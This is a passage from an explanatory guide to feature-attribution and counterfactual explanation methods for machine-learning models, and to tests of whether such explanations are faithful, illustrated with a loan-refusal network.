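A supplier could again choose the reference that suited it, and the credits would still add up. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that a correct total does not show that the reference was appropriate. The paper averages over several references, which is harder to abuse if the reviewer fixes the weights in advance. It also groups related features into blocks, and warns that credit for a block doesn't identify which fact to put in the notice. For example, a block about credit cards could get its credit from a high balance or a low limit.

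An explanation also depends on which output is explained. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether explanations of one model agree when the output is the log-odds, the probability or the accept-or-reject decision. For the loan network and the problem-free baseline, the missed payment gets 59 per cent of the attribution for the log-odds and 57 per cent for the probability. It gets exactly half for the decision, because the product declines only when both problems are present.

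A percentage does not show these choices. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer learns that driving history had a "40% impact" on the premium. A reviewer should ask what comparison produced such a figure, since a missed payment could have an impact of 0, 57 or 100 per cent for the declined loan applicant, depending on the comparison.

### Correlated inputs and protected traits

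Shapley software also needs a rule for filling in the features not yet revealed. The interventional, or marginal, version draws their values from the whole population, regardless of the revealed features. The conditional, or observational, version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the revealed features. The two versions agree if the features are independent, which is rarely true of real data.

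*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the difference with a model that has two yes-or-no inputs and whose output is input 1. Input 2 is a copy of input 1, and half of the people have a 1 in both. For a person with a 1 in both, the average scores are as follows.

| Revealed | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
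| Input 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit to input 1** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Credit to input 2** | **0** | **0.25** |

In the interventional version, revealing input 2 does not change the expected output, because the model doesn't use it. In the conditional version, a 1 in input 2 means that input 1 must also be 1, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Input 2 gets a credit of 0.5 when it is revealed first and 0 when it is revealed last, which averages 0.25. It would also get credit if it were an imperfect copy of input 1. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same model with inputs that agree only some of the time. If they agreed for 90 per cent of people, the conditional credits would be 0.30 for input 1 and 0.20 for input 2.

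Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right version depends on the purpose. The interventional version is better for explaining how a particular model computes its scores, because it gives no credit to an input that the model doesn't use. The conditional version is better for finding which inputs carry information about the outcome, because it shares credit among inputs that carry the same information.

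They tested both on real data. For loans from the site LendingClub, they ranked each applicant's features and replaced them one by one with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. That result was almost inevitable, so it illustrates the argument more than it tests it. The model was a logistic regression, where a feature's interventional credit is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how far the replacement moves the log-odds. In the other test, they used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, since the trained model had picked only some genes from each correlated group.

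For a refusal letter, the reviewer should insist on the interventional version, because the conditional version could name a factor that the model never used, which would break the US rules. The reviewer should also check which version the software computes. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but approximated it with the interventional one, and Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop people from changing that approximation to fit the conditional definition more closely.

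The interventional version also has a weakness, because it uses the model's scores for combinations that may never occur. Suppose missed payments and high debt always went together, so that real applicants only ever scored 0.05 or 0.40, and retraining changed only the two unused scores, to 0.30 for a missed payment alone and 0.02 for high debt alone. Every applicant's score would stay the same. But against the problem-free baseline, the credit for missed payments would rise from 0.20 to 0.315, and the credit for high debt would fall from 0.15 to 0.035. The conditional version would give the two problems equal credit both before and after retraining.

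It is also harder to compute, because it requires estimating how the features depend on each other. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's exact values, the most obvious estimation method gives every feature the same credit, regardless of the model. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate over when to use each version as ongoing.

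The choice matters most for protected traits such as ethnicity. Suppose input 1 is the applicant's district, input 2 is ethnicity, and the two coincide exactly in this city. The interventional credit of 0 for ethnicity correctly shows that the model doesn't use it. But this doesn't mean that the model treats ethnic groups alike, since everyone in one group scores 1 and everyone in the other scores 0. The conditional credit of 0.25 shows that ethnicity and the score are connected, but doesn't prove that the model uses ethnicity.

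Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional values could lead to false accusations that a model uses a particular feature. In their diabetes model, seven of the ten features played no part in the predictions, but all seven received conditional credit. Chen and colleagues see the same behaviour as useful. They trained a model of five-year mortality on health data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index credit because it was correlated with features such as waist size. They suggest using this to detect a model that depends implicitly on a sensitive trait its developers excluded, although they concede that there are other ways to find features that stand in for the trait. Group statistics are still the simpler test, and interventional values can then show which inputs produce a difference between groups.

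### Integrated gradients and saliency maps

A reviewer who has a neural network's weights can also use gradients. The simplest approach calculates the gradient of the score with respect to each input at the applicant's own values. Suppose the loan network also accepts values between 0 and 1, and its score is 0.05 + 0.10m + 0.05d + 0.20md, where m is the missed payment and d is high debt. For the declined applicant, m and d are both 1, so the gradient is 0.30 for the missed payment and 0.25 for high debt.

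Plain gradients can miss an important input entirely. If a network's score rises with each missed payment up to three and then levels off, the gradient for an applicant with five is zero, although the missed payments may be the whole reason for the refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, collects the gradients on the way, and multiplies their average by the distance travelled:

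IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

From the problem-free baseline, the gradient for the missed payment rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.30 and averages 0.20. The gradient for high debt rises from 0.05 to 0.25 and averages 0.15. These averages match the Shapley values, but the two methods often differ. For a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with baselines of 0 and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also argue that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples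 to the uniqueness claims. They then prove versions with different assumptions.

The method has two settings, the baseline and the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough, and recommended checking that the credits add up to the difference between the two scores. With 20 steps, the loan network's credits add up to 0.36 instead of 0.35, an error of about 3 per cent. This check tests the arithmetic, but not whether the baseline was suitable. The method does not work for tree models, which have no useful gradients.

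For an image, the same calculation gives every pixel a number, and software displays the numbers as a saliency map that highlights the pixels that mattered most. Some saliency maps use plain gradients or other techniques, such as Grad-CAM, so a reviewer should check which technique produced the map. The usual baseline for integrated gradients is a black image, so a pixel that is already black always gets zero credit because it doesn't differ from the baseline. If the lender used an image network to check scanned payslips, a map with a black baseline could not highlight the black print. A map with a white baseline could highlight the print, but would give zero credit to the blank paper.

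An attribution map shows which parts of an input influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. A bright patch over an employer's logo on a payslip might mean that the network is responding to the logo, its colour or the quality of the scan. The reviewer has to alter that part of the payslip to find out. Attributions are still useful for spotting odd behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues found that atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions in a chemistry network, and traced this to a flaw in the network's design. They also found that the name "charles" pushed a question-classifying network towards predicting "yes or no question".

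### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations don't divide up the score. To find one, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend searching for the closest input x′ that gives the desired score y′. The search minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d is a measure of distance. The software gradually raises λ until the score is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features, after dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies (its median absolute deviation). This favours explanations that change only a few features. It needs adjusting for many yes-or-no features, however. If most applicants have the same value, the typical variation is zero and the formula divides by it.

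Whether the result makes sense can depend on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test score, and asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. With a simple distance measure, one student would have had to raise their grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the adjusted measure, the student's grades could stay the same, but the test score would have had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9.

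For the declined loan applicant there are two short counterfactuals:

- "If you had not had high debt, your predicted risk would have been 0.15 and we would have approved the loan."
- "If you had not missed a payment, your predicted risk would have been 0.10 and we would have approved the loan."

The counterfactual about debt may be the only one the applicant can act on. Suppose the network counts debt as high above half of income, and the applicant earns €40,000 and owes €22,000. Paying off slightly more than €2,000 would be enough. The applicant can't undo a missed payment, but may be able to wait until it drops off the record. The counterfactual about the payment is still worth sending because, if the record is wrong, the applicant has grounds to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest. Software that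 reported just one, chosen at random or for its lowest resulting score, might leave out the one about debt.

Even the actionable explanation does not guarantee approval. It assumes that everything else stays the same, and an applicant who skips a bill to pay off the debt would break that assumption. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats features as independent, and defend this by arguing that accurate causal models are difficult to build and explain. The lender may also retrain the network before the applicant returns. A careful lender would state in the letter that the advice applies to the current model and assumes the applicant's other circumstances stay the same.

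Counterfactuals can prove that a protected trait affected a decision, but not that it had no effect. In the law school example, the closest counterfactuals for black students included a change of race, which showed that the network's predictions for them depended on it. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, so a reviewer who saw only those would have had no sign of a problem with the network. To test directly for dependence on race, a reviewer should change only race for every applicant in the sample.

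### What each result allows a reviewer to report

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and, like Bordt and colleagues, concludes that none is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Such disagreement doesn't always mean that a method has failed. For the declined applicant, the values for a missed payment were 0.125, 0.20, 0.26 and 0.30, each a correct answer to a slightly different question. A reviewer should therefore report the question and the settings with the number.

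The table uses results for the loan network, except in the row on conditional Shapley values, which uses the copied input. It assumes the software has computed each result accurately. Checking whether an explanation is true of a real model requires separate tests.

| Method and result | What a reviewer can say | What a reviewer cannot say |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance: 0.025 for missed payments, 0.016 for high debt | On these data, this model's predictions suffer more from losing missed payments than from losing high debt | Missed payments raise the risk; another accurate model would rely on them as much |
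| Partial dependence: average score rises from 0.075 to 0.275 | Giving everyone in this population a missed payment raises the average score by 0.20 | Every applicant's score rises by 0.20; missed payments cause defaults |
| LIME: 0.26 and 0.21 | Near this applicant, and at this width, a linear model with these weights imitates the network to the reported accuracy | The network uses these weights; they apply to other applicants |
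| Interventional Shapley values: 0.20 and 0.15 | Of the 0.35 gap between this applicant and one with neither problem, the method assigns 0.20 to the missed payment | Removing the missed payment lowers the score by 0.20 (it lowers it by 0.30); a trait with zero credit has no connection with the decisions |
| Conditional Shapley values: 0.25 for each copy | Knowing either input changes the output one would expect for this person | The model uses both inputs |
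| Integrated gradients: 0.20 and 0.15; saliency maps | Along the line from this baseline, these inputs or pixels account for the change in score | What the network recognised in a highlighted area; an input with zero credit is irrelevant under every baseline |
| Counterfactual: approved without high debt | Changing this input alone would have reversed this decision by this version of the model | Debt was the main reason; the applicant can make the change; inputs that the explanation leaves out did not matter |

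## Test whether an explanation is true of the model

A correctly computed explanation can still give the reviewer a false belief about the model. Six tests help catch this: repeat the run, vary the settings, change the inputs marked as important, randomise the model, try the method on a model whose answer is known, and compare methods. None proves an explanation true, but each can expose a different fault. The reviewer should decide before each test what would count as failure.

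The opaque loan network, used again here as the example, gives a risk of 0.05 to an applicant with neither problem, 0.15 with only a missed payment, 0.10 with only high debt and 0.40 with both. The explanation under test consists of the declined applicant's Shapley values, which are 0.20 for the missed payment and 0.15 for high debt, measured relative to an applicant with neither problem.

### Repeat the run, then vary the settings

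Methods that rely on random samples can give a different answer each time they are run. With two features, the software can calculate Shapley values exactly. If it instead estimated them from ten random orders of adding the features, about one run in six would wrongly rank high debt above the missed payment. With 100 orders, fewer than one run in 100 would.

An explanation fails this test if the order or sign of its leading features changes between identical runs. The usual remedy is to use more samples. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number of samples until the results stopped changing much, and settled on 3,000 for LIME on tabular data. Passing the test shows only that the explanation is stable, since software that gave debt as the reason for every refusal would also pass.

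In the next test, the reviewer changes the settings that the question leaves open, such as the reference applicant or the width of LIME's neighbourhood. The result fails if the finding the reviewer wants to report reverses between equally defensible settings. Sarpong and Commey note that integrated gradients can give most features the opposite sign when the baseline changes from zero to the average input. They consider this a fault only if analysts leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the one correct answer. That is fair to the method, but a refused applicant who asks "why?" has not chosen a baseline, so the reviewer should report the range of answers.

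Other settings can matter as much. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection in radar images, recounts earlier work in which researchers covered parts of a picture with a grey square. Changing the size of the square moved the area that seemed important. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) found the same weakness in circuit analysis. Passing a test therefore supports an explanation only for the settings the reviewer tried.

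### Change the inputs said to matter

If an explanation names an input as important, changing that input should change the output. For the declined applicant, removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.10, and removing the high debt lowers it to 0.15. The missed payment has the larger effect, so the ranking passes. The original loan model used only the broker's name, but its refusal letter cited the applicant's debts. That explanation fails because the score stays at 0.60 if the reviewer sets the debts to zero.

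The pass covers only the ranking for this applicant. Suppose someone reads the Shapley values as a general rule, starting at 0.05 and adding 0.20 for a missed payment and 0.15 for high debt. For an applicant with only a missed payment, the rule gives 0.25 but the model gives 0.15, so using the rule would decline an applicant whom the product approves. The same error occurs for an applicant with only high debt, who gets 0.20 from the rule and 0.10 from the model. The Shapley values are still correct, because they divide only one applicant's score. The reviewer should therefore test the exact claim that will appear in the report or the letter.

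A failure can mislead too. Imagine a model that gives 0.40 to anyone with at least one of the two problems. Removing either problem from an applicant with both would change nothing, though together they are the whole reason for the refusal. The reviewer should remove inputs in groups as well as singly, and should also change some inputs that received little credit, since an explanation may have left out something important. (Researchers test a chain of thought in a similar way, by editing it and seeing whether the answer changes.)

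A reviewer can use infidelity to test the sizes of an explanation's numbers as well as their order. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in the model's output that the explanation predicts and the change that occurs. The table compares the Shapley values with 0.30 and 0.25, the values that LIME approaches as its neighbourhood shrinks.

| Change to the declined applicant | Actual drop in risk | Drop predicted by Shapley values | Drop predicted by narrow LIME |
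|---|---|---|---|
| Remove missed payment | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Remove high debt | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Remove both | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

If the reviewer tests only single removals, LIME has an infidelity of 0, which is better than the 0.01 for the Shapley values. The Shapley values do better when all three changes count equally, with 0.007 against 0.013 for LIME. Which explanation is better therefore depends on which changes matter to the reviewer. For an applicant who can fix one problem at a time, LIME is the better explanation here.

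### Scores that depend on how inputs are removed

Researchers usually summarise removal tests for images and text as curves. A deletion curve shows how removing inputs in order of claimed importance lowers the model's output, and an insertion curve shows how adding them to an empty input in the same order raises it. A steep curve counts as a good result. Two related scores for text are comprehensiveness, the drop in output after removing the words ranked most important, and sufficiency, the drop after keeping only those words.

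In the loan example, the tester can remove a missed payment by entering "no missed payment", which is an ordinary value. A photograph has no pixel value that means "nothing here", so the tester has to cover pixels with black, blur or noise. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) applied the deletion test to more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 images and a standard image network. The ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on what replaced the deleted pixels.

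They then proved that the problem exists even for a linear model. Integrated gradients is one of the best methods when inputs are replaced with zero, but plain gradients is one of the best when random noise is added. The results differ because zeroing an input measures how much it contributes to the score, while adding noise measures how sensitive the score is to it. For example, suppose a linear loan score adds 0.05 to the risk for each missed payment and 0.005 for each €1,000 of debt, and an applicant has one missed payment and €22,000 of debt. Setting the debt to zero lowers the risk by 0.11, compared with 0.05 for the missed payment, so debt seems more important. But adding the same small number to each input changes the score ten times as much through missed payments as through debt.

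Insertion rankings were more stable, but worryingly, this was because the test starts from an unnatural image. Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's normal data, so the score may mostly measure how fast a method restores an image that resembles that data. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and kept the image natural. Picard's team proposes generating a replacement for each network, which reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

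*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, reports a milder example. The same two methods always did best on deletion, but which of them came first depended on the replacement. A reviewer could have relied on the results to identify the top two methods, but not to choose between them.

Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that developers can also inflate comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing the model's predictions or explanations. One way would be to give the model a special rule for altered inputs. Suppose the loan software's removal test left a field blank, and the supplier made the model return 0.01 for any application with a blank. The measured drop for the missed payment would rise from 0.30 to 0.39. Real applicants, who fill in every field, would see no difference.

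A developer can also optimise for the score openly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that optimises the insertion and deletion curves, and acknowledges that such scores can be sensitive to their settings. This is honest, but a good deletion score is weak evidence that a method's explanations are faithful if the method was designed to achieve that score.

Retraining avoids the unnatural inputs. In a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), engineers delete the supposedly important features from all the data, train a new model and measure how much accuracy falls. This takes a lot of computation, and it tests the new model rather than the one under review. If debts and monthly repayments carry the same information, a loan model retrained without debts could be just as accurate using repayments, even if the original relied entirely on debts. It is usually better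 to test the original model with realistic changes to its inputs, choose the replacement values before seeing any scores, and try at least two kinds of replacement.

### Randomise the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model is replaced with a very different one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they progressively replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

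Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without any model. People find such outlines convincing because they usually expect the network to use the object.

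Whether integrated gradients passed depended on whether the reviewer looked at the plus and minus signs of the pixel scores. After several stages of randomisation, a person could still make out the bird in the picture, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But the ranking that included the signs lost all resemblance to the original almost at once.

Suppose the loan network, with random weights, produced scores of 0.30 for neither problem, 0.10 for a missed payment, 0.25 for high debt and 0.20 for both. The Shapley values would change from 0.20 to −0.125 for the missed payment and from 0.15 to 0.025 for high debt, so they would pass the test. The software that attributes every refusal to debt passed the repeat test but would fail this one, because its explanation would not change.

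Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed what a failure means in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even an untrained network's map may highlight it. They built tasks in which only one of two objects determined the label. In one, each image paired a picture from the group that determined the label, such as an espresso, with a picture from another group, such as a baboon. Guided backpropagation now did as well as plain gradients, highlighting the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one.

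Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two further objections to the randomisation test. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two random maps never look alike. Noise would fail the repeat test, which is one reason to run both. Second, randomising the upper layers may leave much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomisation. In some networks, connections that skip over layers also keep the outputs similar. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, which does badly on randomisation, clearly beat several gradient methods on a removal test.

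*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests on images and text and reported that the choice of random weights can matter too.

These objections weaken the test as a way to rank methods, but both groups of critics accept the principle behind it. A reviewer should first check that randomisation changed the model's outputs. If it did and the explanation stayed the same, the reviewer should not use that explanation as evidence about the model until someone finds out why. A pass shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, not that it describes the model correctly.

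### Use a model whose answer is known

A reviewer can test the explanation software on a model built to behave in a known way. The original loan model works well for this. If a customer of the suspect broker scores 0.60 and the applicant used for comparison scores 0.05, an interventional Shapley method should attribute the full difference of 0.55 to the broker's name and nothing to income, debts or missed payments. Any other result means the software or its settings are wrong.

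In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) offer a collection of such tests, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check one function at a time. They wrote small neural networks by hand, each with a single kind of behaviour. In one, a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical feature, as when salary counts differently for younger and older applicants. In another, one feature cancels the effect of a second. A third tests inputs of zero that carry meaning, such as a heart rate of zero. Some explanation methods ignore these inputs because they multiply by the input value. The tests also exposed a discrepancy in how a popular software library implemented one of its methods, which a reviewer might otherwise have blamed on the model.

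The expected answer should describe the model, not the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome from those that the model uses. If a tester invents loan records in which only debt causes default and trains a network on them, the network may still learn to use the broker. An explanation that names the broker would then be right, but a tester who expected "debt" would mark it wrong. Lee and colleagues avoid this by writing the network themselves. A tester can also plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm by experiment that the trained model uses it, and then check whether the explanation ranks it near the top.

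Some of the "known" answers depend on the definition chosen, such as how to divide the effect of a combination of features among them. The safest test cases are those where every reasonable definition gives the same answer, such as an input that the model never uses. A method that gets all of these right may still fail on the supplier's network, which may combine features in ways that no test model does.

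### Compare methods

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees did not expect the numbers to match, since methods use different scales. They worried when methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs.

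The researchers measured all three kinds of disagreement. They applied LIME, a sampled version of SHAP and four gradient methods to models trained on criminal justice records, German credit records, news articles and photographs. Sarpong and Commey reduce the results to a single median, but agreement varied too much for that to be informative:

- On the criminal justice records, which have seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for several of the people.
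- Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit records, which have 20 features.
- On news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.
- On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about large regions (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings). Two gradient methods working on single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

They also showed conflicting explanations to 25 people and asked which they would trust. People often chose a method because it was newer, had better theory behind it or matched their intuition. The last reason is particularly bad, because it favours explanations for being plausible. The paper's most quoted figure is that 86 per cent resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules or don't know how to, but this comes from only 14 people. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no clear method, and two suggested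 measuring faithfulness.

Agreement between two explanation methods doesn't prove that either is right, because they may share a flaw. Developers can also increase agreement by changing the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as adjustable and describes how to train a model so that explanation methods agree about it more. If a supplier did this, matching explanations would be weak evidence that either was right, because the model would have been changed to suit the methods.

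### Whether the methods only answer different questions

Defenders of these methods reply that disagreement is often not a failure, because the methods are meant to answer different questions, as in the case of the declined loan applicant. Sarpong and Commey say that before reporting a real disagreement, an analyst should check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features. They also recommend comparing the methods' baselines and rules for filling in missing features, and measuring the sampling error of each.

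On the criminal justice records in the study by Krishna and colleagues, plain gradients agreed with an averaged version of the same gradients, and integrated gradients agreed with another method that multiplies gradients by inputs, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. One would expect this if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second measures contribution.

*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between explanations to how each method fills in hidden features and how it handles combinations of features. It then looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree. The loan network has two such groups, applicants with high debt and applicants without it. In a review, reporting the effect of a missed payment separately for each group would be more useful than any single combined number.

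The reply doesn't, however, cover sampling noise or software errors, which the earlier tests check for. It also doesn't help someone who has one question and several methods that all appear to answer it. An applicant who asks whether paying off some debt would help needs a yes or a no, not to be told that each method is right in its own terms. A supplier could also use the reply to excuse any result. The reviewer can guard against this by asking what prediction about the model's behaviour follows from each number, and then checking that prediction. If nobody can state one, the number should not be used to support a finding.

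### What an attribution cannot settle

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that some attribution methods can guarantee little about how changing an input affects a model's output. The paper considers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A complete method assigns credits that add up to the difference between the output and its reference value. When a model adds up separate functions of its features, a linear method gives each feature the credit it would get on its own.

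Suppose a model predicts risk using only debt as a share of income. It predicts 0.05 for the reference applicant, who has no debt, and 0.40 for an applicant whose debt is 55 per cent of income. Any complete method must give debt a credit of 0.35. The predicted risk may rise steadily with debt, so that paying some off lowers it. Or it may climb to 0.45 at 45 per cent and then fall, so that paying some off raises it. The credit is 0.35 in both cases, so an adviser who saw only that number could not tell whether paying off some debt would lower or raise the applicant's predicted risk.

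The theorem generalises this example. For any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model with both. Somebody who uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours, such as "rises" and "falls", therefore cannot be sure of doing better than a coin toss. Their worst-case rates of correct answers for the two behaviours add up to no more than 1, which guessing also achieves.

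The theorem assumes that the feature can take many values around the applicant's own, that some of the reference data lie outside that neighbourhood, and that the type of model is flexible enough to change its behaviour between the two. Ordinary neural networks with features such as income satisfy these assumptions. The theorem does not apply to the small loan network because its two features can only be yes or no.

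A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and explained 20 cases per network. They then used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They checked these predictions by moving each feature up and down by a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

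These results leave several ways to get a reliable answer. Attributions work for linear models, and the gradient correctly describes sufficiently small changes. Someone who knows more about the model than its attribution may also be able to rule out the awkward cases. The most general solution is to query the model repeatedly. If its score can change by at most L for each unit of a feature, n random queries within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

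1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give 92 per cent. The number of queries needed rises steeply when features change together, and changing ten at once takes roughly 20,000 for a similar result. This supports the advice from Bordt and colleagues to test decisions directly, at least when only a few features are involved.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here: the ranking puts every pair of features in order. If debts and repayments carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on debts and the next a network that relies on repayments. A ranking that stays the same for both networks is wrong about at least one of them, unless it ties the two features,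 which makes it incomplete.

Ordinary models can also make the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the top three features differed, and in 8 per cent the models had none in common. An applicant's sex could appear among the leading reasons for one model and not for the other. Both explanations may be true, because they describe different models. The advice to repeat an analysis after retraining therefore holds even when every decision stays the same. Features that carry almost the same information are best reported as a tie or a single group.

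## Check whether explanations help people find faults and make better decisions

An explanation can describe the model accurately without helping the person who reads it. A reviewer may look at a correct attribution and miss the fault behind it. A loan officer may find a correct explanation so reassuring that they accept a wrong score. Faithfulness tests cannot detect either problem because they involve only the model and the explanation. Measuring how well people do requires planting faults and counting the faults they find.

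### Faults that people have found with explanations

The best-known cases of explanations exposing faults come from image recognition. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used explanations to show that a classifier recognised horses partly by a source tag, a line of text printed on many of the horse photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), was reading his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reported that models for detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays similarly relied on signs of which hospital had taken the image.

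These cases prove that explanations can expose a serious fault, as reading the pneumonia model did. We cannot tell from them how often this happens, because nobody knows how many visible faults reviewers missed.

### Tests with planted faults

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained an image network to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the backgrounds. Given pictures of sky or bamboo with no animal, it still chose the matching label 97 per cent of the time. The attribution maps correctly highlighted the background.

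The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality assurance testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and attribution maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. With maps from plain gradients, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both models. Most testers noticed that the faulty model's maps did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended it anyway.

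The testers more firmly rejected a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2. But they did so mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong, and they made little use of the maps. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might behave differently in a task where they have no expertise. A loan reviewer has a harder task than these testers, since nobody can tell from an application whether the applicant will repay.

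The testers at least had pictures in which the fault was visible. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when the reviewer does not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and marked one class in the training data with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. To check whether a trained network relied on the mark, they added it to other pictures. They called a network faulty if more than 85 per cent of those pictures switched to the marked class, and sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

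They tested three kinds of explanation: feature attributions, a concept method called TCAV, and rankings of training examples by their influence on a prediction. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on an idea that the user has defined, such as "stripes".

If a picture contained the tag, the faulty network's attribution maps usually highlighted it. But a reviewer who does not suspect the tag may look only at pictures without one, where the maps have no tag to highlight. Similarly, somebody has to think of stripes before the concept method can test for them. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it, probably because blur changes how an area looks without adding an object.

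The attribution methods also raised false alarms. In tagged pictures, they often highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated models on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible spurious features. The table shows the median ratings. Its ratings for feature attributions are for SmoothGrad, a version of the gradient method.

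| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
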